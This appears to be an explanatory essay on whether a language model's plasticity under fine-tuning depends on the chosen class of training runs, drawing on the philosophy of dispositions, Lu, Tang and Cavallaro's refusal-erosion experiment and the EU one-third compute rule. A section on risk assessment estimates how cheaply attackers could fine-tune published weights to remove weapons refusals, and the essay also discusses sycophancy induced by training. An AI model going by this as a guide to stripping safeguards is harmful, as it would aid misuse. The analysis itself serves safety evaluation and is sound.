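# Is a language model's plasticity under fine-tuning relative to the training one chooses to apply?

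## What it means to call a language model plastic

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, then train it more briefly to make it a usable assistant. Anyone who has the weights can then train it further. Some models change a great deal under this further training, and others hardly change at all. A model's plasticity is how much its behaviour changes under further training, or how little training a given change needs.

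Suppose two models give the same answer to every question in a large set of tests. A developer then trains both on the same few hundred examples. One begins to flatter its users, praising weak essays and agreeing with false claims, while the other answers as before. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) defines as excessive agreement or flattery, often at the cost of truth. In April 2025, an update that OpenAI had tuned on users' thumbs-up ratings made its model GPT-4o praise nearly everything users showed it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Neither offline tests nor trials on live users had caught the problem, according to Lambert's lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*.

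In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) define a trait as a score computed from a model's inputs and outputs, such as the percentage of questions it answers truthfully, and a character as a list of such scores. By this definition, the two imagined models had the same character before the extra training, at least on the inputs where they gave the same answers. Ward, Yang and colleagues deliberately leave out internal states because they want to describe models without treating them as people.

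Hüttemann and Kaiser observe in *Potentiality in the Sciences* that a courageous person and a timid one may behave alike for years, until they see a group of boys attack a child. Their similar behaviour up to then leaves open what each would do. The comparison with models is imperfect, because the attack prompts the courageous person to act on a trait they already have, whereas training on the few hundred examples changes the model's weights. The difference between the two models shows only in the results of that training.

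### The settings of a training run

Any claim about plasticity is a claim about training, so it needs the vocabulary of training.

Pre-training is the first and by far the longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge general collection. More pre-training brings more knowledge and skill. Fine-tuning is any later training, usually on far less data, and more of it pulls behaviour further towards whatever the new examples contain or reward. One form, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate sample answers. Another, preference optimisation, raises the probability of whichever answer in a pair a judge preferred. A third, reinforcement learning, rewards answers that pass some check.

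The learning rate sets how much the weights change at each training step. Raising it makes the same examples change the model more, and beyond some point training becomes unstable. The budget is the amount of training allowed, counted in examples, steps or computation. With a larger budget, a model usually learns more of the new material and forgets more of the old. In one experiment in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a model's results on mathematics problems kept improving until about the twelfth pass through the data, by which time it had lost about 5.5 percentage points on its earlier tasks.

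LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by keeping all the original weights fixed and training a small added module, as *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) describes. The module changes each weight matrix by the product of two thin matrices, and the rank is the number of columns in the first and of rows in the second. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536. A higher rank permits more complex changes and more side effects. In the experiments of *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), rank controlled how much of its earlier ability a model lost. After fine-tuning on programming instructions, the score on tests of older abilities was 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64 and 0.414 with full fine-tuning.

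The data distribution is which kinds of examples the training set contains, and in what proportions. Raising the share of one kind shifts the model's behaviour towards that kind, though the effect can be hard to predict from reading the examples. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, a model trained on data from a sycophantic teacher model's answers becomes sycophantic too, even though the data look neutral.

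An intervention class is a set of training runs defined by chosen limits on these settings. One such class is all LoRA runs at rank 16 or below, on at most 1,000 examples of office correspondence, at a learning rate no higher than 0.0001.

### A matched pair that came apart

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) report the closest real case to the two imagined models, though they measured refusal of harmful requests rather than flattery. They made six copies of a partly pre-trained model with about a billion weights, then finished pre-training each copy on 500 million tokens (word fragments) from a different source. One copy was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts. All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse,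 and the same preference optimisation, which aimed at helpfulness and was unrelated to refusal.

After supervised fine-tuning, the web copy and the safety copy scored within about a point of each other on refusal, general ability and following instructions. Preference optimisation then lowered the web copy's refusal score by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0. On one benchmark of unsafe requests, the drops were 51.9 and 35.7 points.

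With only three repetitions per copy, finding no significant difference beforehand is weak evidence that there was none. But the web copy began only slightly ahead on refusal, at 89.5% against the safety copy's 88.2%, and that gap is too small to account for the eight-point difference in how much the two lost. Scale is a more serious limit. When Lu and colleagues added the same amount of text to the training of a model that had already been trained on about 4 trillion tokens, the safety copy's advantage shrank to about half a point. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect this particular cause to matter much in a fully trained model, but it does show that two models can pass the usual tests equally well and still respond differently to the next round of training.

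### Triggers and responses

A glass sitting untouched on a shelf is fragile because it would break if struck. Philosophers call such a property a disposition and define it by a trigger and a response. On the simplest analysis, which Ryle, Goodman and Quine all endorsed, an object is disposed to give response M in condition C if and only if it would give M if C came about (*Dispositions*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). A language model's tendency to flatter is a disposition of this kind. The trigger is a user showing the model a poor essay, and the response is praise.

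A language model's plasticity is a second-order disposition, meaning a disposition to gain, lose or change other dispositions. Iron has a disposition of this kind. An ordinary iron bar does not attract nails, but a strong magnet can magnetize it so that it does, and no magnet can do this to copper. For a language model, the trigger is a training run, and the response is a change in a first-order disposition, such as the tendency to flatter or refuse.

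Dispositions can be of higher and higher order. C. D. Broad analysed such dispositions in his *Examination of McTaggart's Philosophy* (1933), and *Broad on "Supreme Dispositions"* (Tomas, 1951), a reply to him, added the example of coal tar. If chemists need n steps to make silk out of coal tar, then silk's first-order dispositions are dispositions of order 1 + n in the coal tar. Developers also train models in steps. Before supervised fine-tuning, a copy in the experiment was two training stages away from the refusal it would show at the end, so by the same count its disposition to refuse was third-order.

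The model that turned flattering was not flattering before the training. It had only a readiness to become flattering, and a claim of plasticity describes that readiness. C. B. Martin's well-known counterexample to the simple analysis helps show why the two differ. A dead wire is connected to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct if touched, but it is dead now, because the device changes the wire rather than revealing what it already was. Training changes the model in the same way.

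Everyday words for dispositions usually leave the trigger unstated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether "fragile" covers twisting and shaking as well as striking. It also notes that "arsenic is poisonous" normally means poisonous to humans, which is clear from context. "Plastic" leaves much more unstated than "poisonous" does.

### Measuring the change

Let m be a model and i a training run, including its data, budget, learning rate and adjustable weights. For a given behaviour and a way of scoring it, D(m, i) is the size of the change that run i makes in model m, for instance the difference between its flattery rate before and after. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so in practice D is an average over several repetitions. The 32.2 and 24.0 points of lost refusal are values of D for two models and the same run.

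A single value of D describes one model under one run. To call the model plastic without further qualification, someone has to summarise D over a whole intervention class I, and there are at least three ways to do it:

- the largest value of D(m, i) for any run i in I;
- the average value of D(m, i) over the runs in I;
- the least cost of any run in I for which D(m, i) reaches a set target, where a lower cost means a more plastic model.

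These can disagree completely. The table compares three invented models across a class of three runs, which train on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples of flattering answers. The first three columns of figures give D in percentage points of added flattery. The target is 30 points.

| Model | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | Largest D | Average D | Examples needed to reach the target |
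|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 15 | 90 | 90 | 35 | 10,000 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 1,000 |
| C | 30 | 33 | 36 | 36 | 33 | 100 |

Model A is the most plastic when measured by the largest change training can produce, B when measured by the average change, and C when measured by the least training needed to produce a change. These rankings differ even though none of the measurements is mistaken. A firm worried about a determined attacker has reason to look at the largest change, and one worried about small accidents in routine fine-tuning has reason to look at the least training needed.

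The average has its own problem, because each run needs a weight. Suppose a class allows any learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0001. Spreading the weight evenly over that interval puts about 91% of it on rates above 0.00001, while spreading it evenly on a logarithmic scale, as experimenters often do when they search for a good rate, puts half of it there. A similar problem arises in philosophy for David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's proposal that one thing is more disposed than another to break when struck if it would break in a greater proportion of the possible strikings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection that there are infinitely many possible cases and no obvious non-arbitrary standard for comparing the sizes of such sets.

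### Four choices in one short sentence

The claim "this model is plastic" therefore leaves four choices unstated: which fine-tuning runs count, which behaviour matters, how to measure its change, and how to summarise the results.

The choice of runs alone can reverse a conclusion about which model is more plastic. Without the run with 10,000 examples, model A goes from having the largest change of the three models to having the smallest.

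The choice of which behaviour to measure matters just as much. Lu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to teach the web copy and the safety copy to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned about equally well, rising from near zero to 59.4% and 58.7% correct. Over the same training, refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy. The web copy was therefore more plastic in refusal, even though the two were about equally plastic in arithmetic.

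Plasticity could also be measured by how far the weights moved, rather than by changes in behaviour. During preference optimisation, the weights of both copies moved by almost the same relative amount, about 0.0017, in the one repetition that the researchers checked. Distance in weights therefore did not show the difference that appeared in the refusal counts. In other cases, the measures give the same order but different sizes of gap. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) followed the effect of the same small disturbance from two checkpoints, which are saved states of a model in training. After 1,000 further steps, the relative distance in weights was 0.39 to 0.40 for the sensitive checkpoint and below 0.015 for the stable one. The model's top choice of next token had changed in about 27% of cases for the sensitive checkpoint and 1 to 1.5% for the stable one. The effect was thus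 roughly twenty times larger for the sensitive checkpoint on both measures, but several hundred times larger on a third, the standard statistical divergence between the two sets of predictions.

Once a speaker has made all four choices, an experimenter can test the claim by carrying out the runs. The dispute is over how to make those choices, especially the choice of I, the intervention class. Does anything about models or training favour one class over the others, or does the choice only reflect the purposes of the person making the claim? The answer also bears on whether a successor model can share its predecessor's plasticity.

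On one view, plasticity is always relative to the investigator's purpose, because enough training can turn almost any model into almost anything, and only a purpose can set a limit on how much training counts. On a second view, there is a normal range of training for models of a given kind, and that range sets the standard regardless of anyone's purpose. On a third, plasticity is a property of the model's state, so a researcher can measure it without choosing a class of training runs. A fourth view replaces the single trait with a response curve, which plots the change in behaviour against the amount or kind of training.

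## The view that plasticity is relative to the investigator's purpose

With no training, no model changes. With unlimited training, a developer could turn any model into any other model of the same design. Differences in plasticity appear only somewhere between these extremes, and someone has to decide where to look. In steps, the argument for relativity runs as follows:

1. With unlimited training, developers can give every model of a given architecture the same behaviour, so over that intervention class all of these models are equally plastic. (An architecture is the layout of a model's calculations, without the values of its weights.)
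2. With no training, no behaviour changes, so over that class all models are equally rigid.
3. Any difference in plasticity therefore appears only over classes between the two extremes.
4. Nothing except an investigator's purpose favours one of those classes over another.
5. Plasticity therefore belongs to the investigator's choice and not to the model.

### Three conclusions of different strength

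Someone who accepts the last line might mean any of three things. The weakest, incompleteness, is that "this model is plastic" is incomplete until the speaker names an intervention class, just as "Anna is taller" is incomplete until the speaker says than whom. A stronger claim, purpose-dependence, is that only a purpose can supply the class. The strongest, nihilism, is that no fact about the model makes the sentence true or false.

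To show incompleteness, it is enough that the ranking of models can change with the class, as it did for the invented models A, B and C when the run with 10,000 examples was excluded. This does not depend on what unlimited training could achieve.

The view that plasticity is relative to the investigator's purpose rests on the claim that only a purpose can favour one class of training over another. The earlier steps do not support that claim. They show that the two extreme classes are useless for comparing models, but something other than a purpose might still distinguish the classes in between. Anyone who thinks that models have a normal range of training, or that researchers can measure plasticity from a model's state, rejects this claim.

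Nihilism also needs an unlisted premise, that once someone has fixed the class, the result no longer depends on which model the experimenter trains. This premise is true when there is no training and may be true when training is unlimited, but it is false in between. In Lu, Tang and Cavallaro's experiment, the same preference optimisation reduced refusal by about eight points more in the web copy than in the safety copy. Because the training was the same, any part of that difference that wasn't due to chance came from the models.

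Speed shows why neither incompleteness nor purpose-dependence leads to nihilism. Suppose a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 5 kilometres an hour while the train travels at 100. She is moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and at 105 relative to the ground, so "her speed" is incomplete until someone names a frame of reference. People may choose the frame to suit their purposes. A passenger looking for the buffet car cares about the carriage, and an engineer studying collisions cares about the ground. But their purposes do not change her speed in either frame.

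### How hard a blow counts

Philosophers who write about dispositions have met the same difficulty with "fragile". Nearly any solid object breaks if it is hit hard enough, so calling something fragile seems to require specifying a force.

One answer is to describe the blow exactly. Manley and Wasserman consider and reject this answer in a 2008 paper, which Vetter discusses in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* Their example of an exact trigger is a drop on Earth from one metre, onto a surface of a stated hardness, through a substance of a stated density. They imagine a sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel. The block withstands heavy forces, but if someone drops it on one particular corner, at just the right angle and force, a chain reaction breaks it. If the exact trigger describes that drop, the block counts as fragile, which is plainly wrong. Conversely, a crystal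 glass might survive one exact drop but break in all the others.

Manley and Wasserman hold that an object is disposed to break when dropped if and only if it would break in a suitable proportion of possible drops. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which proportion is suitable depends partly on the trigger and partly on the context in which someone makes the claim.

Much of this also applies to training. An odd set of examples might make an otherwise resistant model flatter its users, but one such run is poor grounds for calling the model plastic, so a plasticity claim should cover a class of runs. Manley and Wasserman are right that the concrete block is not fragile, but it would still be a bad choice for a bank vault if burglars knew about the corner. Security teams likewise have a special interest in a model's Achilles' heels, because an attacker can search for the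 one training set that works and use only that one.

Vetter's objection to Manley and Wasserman also applies to training. She imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking in every kind of drop. If a kind of drop counts towards fragility only when the object would certainly break in it, then no kind counts, and an object that nearly always breaks is not fragile. Vetter instead counts individual drops, each specified down to its outcome. In training, a kind of drop corresponds to a run with all its settings fixed, and an individual drop corresponds to one repetition of that run, with its own random order of examples. If 99 repetitions out of 100 make a model flatter its users, Vetter's method counts 99 cases of change and one of resistance, whereas a method that required certainty would count the model as unchanged.

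Choi (2008), in *The incompleteness of dispositional predicates*, agrees with the philosopher Elizabeth Prior that "fragile" and "soluble" are incomplete in this way, but argues that some other dispositional words are complete as they stand. The reason to think "plastic" incomplete is therefore that whether a model counts as plastic depends on which training one applies, not simply that the word names a disposition.

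Experiments also suggest that purposes affect how people use such words. *Context-dependence of dispositional ascriptions* proposes that people judge the strength of a disposition by adding up an object's responses across situations, weighting each response by how relevant the situation is. In three experiments on vulnerability, fragility, flammability and solubility, people judged a disposition stronger when it would show itself in situations that were actual rather than merely possible, that someone intended to bring about, or that had high stakes.

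Applied to models, this proposal defines the plasticity of model m as the weighted sum of w(i) × D(m, i) over all the runs in the class, where w(i) is the relevance of run i. Suppose a firm that nearly always fine-tunes on small sets gives the runs with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, while a security team gives them weights of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. The three invented models then score as follows, in points of added flattery.

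| Model | Firm's weighted score | Security team's weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.8 | 74.3 |
| B | 28.5 | 66.0 |
| C | 30.8 | 35.3 |

From the same nine measurements, the firm ranks C first and A last, and the security team does the reverse. The experiments support the idea that people weigh situations in this way, at least for glass and salt. They do not show that the weights are part of what makes the claim true, since people might also overestimate how likely a danger is when the stakes are high.

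Experimenters can test a model's plasticity more directly than a glass's fragility. A glass breaks only once, so nobody can observe what the same glass would have done in a hundred different drops, and a claim about its fragility has to stay partly hypothetical. But an experimenter can copy a model's weights a hundred times, train every copy differently, and record how each one changes.

### What unlimited training includes

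The argument begins with the claim that unlimited training makes all models of one architecture equally plastic. The reasoning is that two such models have the same number of weights, so some change to the first model's weights would make them identical to the second's, and the first model would then do whatever the second does.

It is less certain that training would find that change. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists some ordinary ways for fine-tuning to fail. It may learn too little from each example or, in some architectures, never converge on a solution. Even with unlimited examples, the training method can limit how the weights change. LoRA at rank 8 can change each weight matrix only by a matrix of rank 8 or less, and the difference between two independently trained models will usually have a much higher rank.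 The opening step therefore holds only if every weight is adjustable and the training method always succeeds.

Even if both conditions hold, a more serious problem remains. If any change to the weights is allowed, one could copy another model's file over the original. This would make the first model behave exactly like the second with almost no computation, but it would be strange to conclude that the first model was easily influenced, because nothing about it affected the result.

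Let F(m, i) be the model that run i produces from the starting model m. If i is an overwriting run, then F(m, i) = F(n, i) for every pair of starting models m and n of that architecture. The size of the change can still depend on the starting model, so D is misleading here. Suppose the copied model flatters its users 95% of the time. A model that began at 10% then changes by 85 points, and one that began at 60% changes by 35. The 50-point gap comes only from their starting points and not from how they respond to training.

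The nearest case in the philosophy of dispositions is Martin's dead wire, which a device makes live at the moment of touch. Lewis accepts in *Finkish Dispositions* that Martin refuted the simple conditional analysis. In Lewis's amended version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, an object has a disposition only if it has some intrinsic property that, if kept for long enough, would join with the trigger in causing the response. The dead wire has no such property, because the device has to supply it.

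Lewis's idea that an object must help to cause its own response applies to training. A training run reveals something about a model's plasticity only if its outcome depends on the starting model. Lewis's condition cannot apply word for word, however, because training changes at least some of the model's weights while it responds.

An experimenter can test for this by starting the same run from random weights. If the resulting model behaves just like the one trained from the original, the original contributed nothing. The original clearly contributes to a run on 1,000 examples of office correspondence, because a model trained on them from random weights would still produce gibberish. It might contribute nothing to a run that repeats the whole of pre-training with new data and a high enough learning rate.

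This requirement sets an upper limit on the intervention class. The limit follows from what it means for a model to have a disposition, and it applies whatever the investigator wants to know. It may not be sharp, since the influence of the starting weights can fade gradually, and an experimenter has to decide how small a remaining difference to ignore. The requirement also doesn't determine how much training to use below the limit. Runs on 100 examples and runs on 10,000 examples can both depend heavily on the starting model, yet the ranking of models A and C reverses between them.

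Another weakness of the opening step is that it holds only if D is summarised by the largest change that any run produces. Suppose that plasticity is instead the least training needed to reach a target. Model C needs 100 examples to gain 30 points of flattery and model A needs 10,000, so they differ in plasticity even if nobody limits the amount of training. The investigator must still choose a target and a unit for measuring training, and must rule out copying, which takes the same small amount for every model.

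So unlimited training does not make all models equally plastic. Once a run erases the starting model, it no longer makes sense to ask how plastic that model is, and before that point models may differ. The argument for relativity therefore loses its first step. Its most important step still stands, because many classes of training stop short of erasing the model, and no one has yet given a reason to prefer any of them.

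### A purpose that fixes the class

The moderate version of the view rejects nihilism and holds that, once a stated purpose determines which training procedures are relevant, a claim about a model's plasticity is an ordinary factual claim. Risk assessment is the example that best supports this version.

For example, a developer might plan to publish a model with 8 billion weights, pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, and an assessor might have to judge whether a small criminal group could remove its refusal to help with weapons. The assessor first considers what access the group would have. If outsiders could use the model only through a service without fine-tuning, they couldn't train it, so its plasticity wouldn't matter to this risk unless someone stole the weights. If the developer sold fine-tuning as a service, the assessor would need to consider only the training runs that the service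 allowed after any data screening. Because the developer will publish the weights, the assessor needs to consider every run the group can afford, including those that adjust all the weights.

The next factor is compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training uses. Suppose the group has $10,000, and a suitable processor costs $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. The group can pay for 5,000 hours, or about 7.2 × 10²¹ operations. By a common rule of thumb, full training takes about six operations per weight for each token, which is 48 billion operations per token for this model. The group can afford to train on about 150 billion tokens, or 1% of the original amount.

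A small group is likely to run out of data before compute, because it does not have 150 billion tokens of weapons advice. It might write a few thousand examples, collect more from public sources, or generate them with another model. The assessor might settle on a limit of 50,000 examples and let the group reuse them as often as it likes. That limit then matters much more than the limit on compute.

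The assessor cannot hire the criminals, so a red team of testers plays the attacker instead. Redwood Research calls this human-bounding elicitation. Elicitation here means getting the most dangerous performance out of a model. The aim is to set an upper bound on what a human adversary could achieve by modifying or using it. The method works if the red team is more capable than the people it stands in for. Redwood Research's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and are probably more skilled.

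For this purpose, the largest change is also a better measure than the average, because an attacker keeps only the best run. The red team cannot try every run in the class, so its best result may fall short of the true maximum. That is acceptable as long as real attackers would search less well.

Redwood Research distinguishes this from a second kind of elicitation, which addresses the worry that ordinary inputs might unlock dangerous behaviour after release, without anyone modifying the model. The techniques are similar and may again include fine-tuning, but what a criminal could afford no longer determines how much training to use. Too much training could even defeat the purpose. A model trained on a billion tokens of virology will probably do better on a virology test regardless of its earlier ability, so a high score would be little evidence about the model that the developer is about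 to release.

The assessor should also exclude runs that ruin the model's general ability. Suppose one run cuts refusal from 90% to 5% but also cuts the score on general tests from 70 to 20, while another cuts refusal to 30% and leaves the general score at 68. The first run reduces refusal more, by 85 points against 60, but the resulting model agrees to help and then gives instructions that are useless to a group that wants a weapon. The assessor can require a minimum general score, say 65, and take the largest change among the runs that meet it.

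That minimum comes from the investigator's purpose, not from the idea of plasticity. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records needs to detect a collapse from 70 to 20, and excluding it would hide the danger. The loss may also depend on the starting model, since one model can collapse under a training run that does little damage to another. Ruining a model therefore differs from overwriting it, because the starting model makes no difference to overwriting.

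The purpose may set a further limit on which training runs count. If the group could download another model that already gives the same help, or train one for $8,000, then a $10,000 run on this model adds little to the danger. The assessor can leave out any run that costs more than getting the same behaviour elsewhere. This limit will usually be well below the cost of training that erases the starting model, and it will fall whenever another developer publishes a cheaper way to get that behaviour.

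An investigator's purpose does not always determine whether a model counts as plastic. Two careful assessors with the same worry could disagree over whether a plausible group has $10,000 or $100,000 to spend. If the model resists training at both budgets, the disagreement does not matter. If it resists at the lower budget but not the higher, the answer depends on which budget they assume, and they should report the budget at which the model stopped resisting.

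Attackers' methods also improve, so a class that depends on a purpose also needs a date. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could ever find a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community, and suggests forecasting improvements or repeating the tests as methods advance. Repeating the tests works while the developer controls the weights and can respond to a bad result, but it works much less well after publication, when the developer cannot take the weights back.

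### The European Commission's one-third rule

Regulators have had to choose a class too. The European Commission (2025) set a limit on modification in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which interpret the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Under the Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. When another company fine-tunes the model, regulators have to decide whether that company becomes a provider as well.

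According to the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification uses training compute "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model". Reports that a modifier becomes a provider above one third have the right figure, but they treat a sign of significant change as its definition. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold, and that a modifier who exceeds it has to document only the modification.

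The Commission explains that the threshold is a fraction because a fixed amount would treat large and small models unequally. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples, so the same extra data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. An ordinary modification doesn't change the number of weights, so a third of the compute means roughly a third of the data. For the model with 8 billion weights, that is 5 trillion tokens, about 33 times what the criminal group could afford.

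If the modifier cannot determine or estimate the original compute, the guidelines substitute a third of a fixed legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model carries systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it does not. An earlier draft seems to have used a much lower figure, around 3 × 10²¹ according to a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. If that is right, the criminal group's run would have been above the draft's figure but is below the final one, although neither the model nor the run changed.

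The rule also depends on who does the training, because it applies only to downstream companies. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. If the original provider and a downstream company carried out the same run on the same weights, only the downstream company could become a new provider. This distinction makes good sense as a way of assigning legal duties, because the original provider already has them, but it would make no sense as a description of plasticity.

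The rule gives the moderate version mixed support. The Commission's purpose explains why the measure is relative, why it counts compute, and why it covers only some companies. It does not explain why the fraction is a third rather than a quarter or a half. According to the guidelines, the Commission expects that much compute to bring a significant change, but this expectation would fit several other fractions equally well. The guidelines also say the Commission may change its approach as technology and the market develop.

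The threshold also does not mark the point at which a model's character changes. Preference optimisation usually takes a small fraction of the compute of pre-training, yet it reduced the web copy's refusal by 32.2 points. A developer who used the Commission's one-third threshold as the limit for a plasticity claim would allow far more training than most changes of character need.

### One model with two characters

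Critics of the moderate version can object that it gives one model two characters. A firm that fine-tunes on 100 examples at a time finds no increase in model A's flattery and calls the model steady, while a security team that allows for 10,000 examples finds an increase of 90 points and calls it easily changed. If plasticity is part of a model's character, A's character seems to change depending on who is asking about it, even though its weights are the same.

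The two claims no longer conflict once each speaker states the intervention class. Fine-tuning Model A on 100 examples does not increase its flattery, while fine-tuning on 10,000 raises it by 90 points. Both statements are true of the same weights, and anyone with an exact copy of A could check them. The firm's purpose determines which run it asks about, but if the small run had added 20 points, the firm's claim would have been false however much the firm wanted a steady model.

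The reply works, but it gives model A a separate trait for every class that anyone might name, rather than one trait called plasticity. Someone who says only that A is plastic has not said which trait they mean. People can call a colleague stubborn without stating how much persuasion they have in mind, and others usually understand them, because everyone has a rough idea of how much persuasion is ordinary. To use "plastic" in the same way, speakers would need a shared assumption about the amount of training.

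## The view that a normal range of training fixes the standard

On the normal-range view, each kind of model has a range of training that is normal for it, and a plastic model is one that changes a lot within that range. We judge stubbornness in people similarly. A stubborn man changes less than most people do under ordinary influences such as conversation, teaching, praise, blame and disappointment. He is still stubborn if a surgeon could make him agreeable by damaging his brain, because people take it for granted that surgery is excluded. An investigator would discover a model's normal range rather than choose it, and could be mistaken about it. If the view is right, something other than a purpose favours one intervention class over the rest.

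Unlike ordinary influences, brain surgery is rare, plays no part in forming most people's characters, and changes a person without giving them any reason to change. People seldom have to decide which of these differences matters, because the influences that are common in human life are mostly also the ones that form character, and many of them work through reasons. In a language model's training, these features need not occur together. The developer's training forms the model's character, but customers' training may be more common, and neither has to involve reasons.

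### States, conditions and capacities

In the eighth chapter of the *Categories*, Aristotle distinguishes states from conditions. States, such as knowledge and justice, last and are hard to change, while conditions, such as heat, chill and sickness, come and go quickly. Even someone with a modest grasp of a science, he writes, seems to keep it unless illness or something similar changes him greatly. This exception works in the same way as leaving surgery aside. Aristotle expects his readers to know which changes are extraordinary for a human being, and he does not ask whether knowledge could survive every possible change.

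Aristotle's distinction between settled states and passing conditions applies to a model that already behaves in some way. Suppose two models each refuse 90% of harmful requests, and a firm trains both on 1,000 examples of office correspondence. The first then refuses 88% and the second 40%. Refusal seems to be a settled state in the first model and a passing condition in the second. But this conclusion assumes that training on office correspondence is an ordinary event for a model and not the equivalent of a serious illness. Aristotle could rely on common knowledge of human life to make that judgement, but no such common knowledge exists for models.

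Aristotle also says that one might call a condition, such as a sickness, a state if it lasts so long that it becomes part of a person's nature and is very hard to change. So the same behaviour can be a condition in one model and a state in another, and further training might change it from one to the other.

In *De Anima* II.5, Aristotle distinguishes two ways of being able to know grammar. A person who has never studied it can know it in the sense that human beings are the kind of creature that can learn it, but teaching has to change him before he can use it. A person who has studied it can use it whenever he likes without further teaching, if nothing prevents him. Both differ from someone who is using it now, for example to recognise a particular letter.

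A pre-trained model that answers harmful requests, but that a developer could train to refuse them, is like the untaught person. A model that has learned to refuse, but isn't currently receiving a harmful request, is like the person who has studied. Fine-tuning moves a model from the first state to the second, and a harmful request then triggers the refusal. "This model can refuse" could describe either model, but only the first still needs training. Plasticity concerns how readily training moves a model between the two states.

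Aristotle holds that an untaught person has the potential to know because of his kind and matter. Every human being has this potential, so it doesn't distinguish quick learners from slow ones. Similarly, it may be true of every model with a given architecture that a developer could train it to refuse. Calling a model plastic also implies a degree of trainability, which depends on how much training counts as normal.

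### Innate traits

Biologists met this difficulty with the word "innate". The British biologist C. H. Waddington pictured a developing embryo as a ball rolling down a valley. If a small disturbance pushes the ball up the side, it rolls back to the same course. He called such development canalized. The philosopher André Ariew uses this idea to define a trait as innate to the degree that its development is bound to reach a particular end state despite fluctuations in the environment, both at the start and along the way. His earlier article *Innateness and Canalization* (1996) rejects two rival definitions, high heritability and a flat norm of reaction, which means that the trait's value stays the same across environments.

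In Khalidi's (2015) summary, an end state is canalized to the degree that its development is insensitive to "a range of environmental conditions", but the range is left unspecified. Human arms develop in much the same way across many diets and climates, but they may not develop properly if the mother takes thalidomide early in pregnancy. Few people would conclude from this that arms are not innate. One way to defend the claim that they are innate is to call thalidomide abnormal. Another is to say that arm development is canalized against diet and climate but not against thalidomide. This second description doesn't depend on any idea of what is normal.

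Defining innateness as insensitivity to ordinary conditions also counts some learned beliefs as innate. Nearly everyone comes to believe that water is wet, whatever their upbringing, but they learn it from experience. The belief is widespread because water is wet everywhere, not because some process corrects for disturbances. This objection applies fully to a definition that requires only a uniform result. Ariew's account partly avoids it, because Waddington's valley requires a process that keeps development on course.

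### Evolvability

Evolvability, the capacity to evolve, is a closer parallel to plasticity than innateness is, because both are capacities to change. Brown bases her account in *What evolvability really is* on an example about limbs. Four-legged animals and their descendants tend to have front and back limbs of equal length, because much the same genes control the growth of both. This link between the limbs stayed strong in monkeys that walk on four legs but weakened in the ancestors of apes, including humans. Biologists who studied the difference described the apes as more evolvable.

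Brown analyses such claims as probabilities. The evolvability of a population is the objective probability that it will have some feature f at time t, given its internal features x and the relevant features b of its environment:

Pr(f at t, given x and b)

The claim about apes then means that ancestral apes were more likely than ancestral monkeys to evolve varied limb lengths over the same time and in the same environment. Because the analysis concerns what the population's internal features contribute, Brown tries to leave natural selection out of x and b. She doubts that anyone can do this cleanly, since temperature, for instance, can both change the mutation rate and act as a selection pressure.

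Biologists and philosophers disagree about what has this disposition. Brown attributes it to populations. Love (2003), in *Evolvability, Dispositions, and Intrinsicality*, distinguishes the dispositions of individuals from those of populations, and concludes that some cases of evolvability do not lie wholly within a population. Brigandt, Villegas and colleagues (2021), in *Evolvability as a Disposition*, hold that the question has several possible answers. A review by Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), *Evolvability*, gives different answers for different time scales, from traits and populations over short periods to developmental systems and genomes over very long ones. Someone who calls a language model plastic could likewise mean one set of weights, a design, or a series of models from one developer. A series might change greatly from version to version even if each finished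 model resisted fine-tuning.

What counts as the trigger is also unsettled. In *An epistemic argument for evolutionary dispositions*, Villegas and Morales Carbonell (2024) include mutations and the genetic recombination that selection brings about among the triggers of evolvability. They imagine a species that is very prone to evolve feathers and wings, but a meteorite wipes it out. The species was evolvable even though it never met the right trigger.

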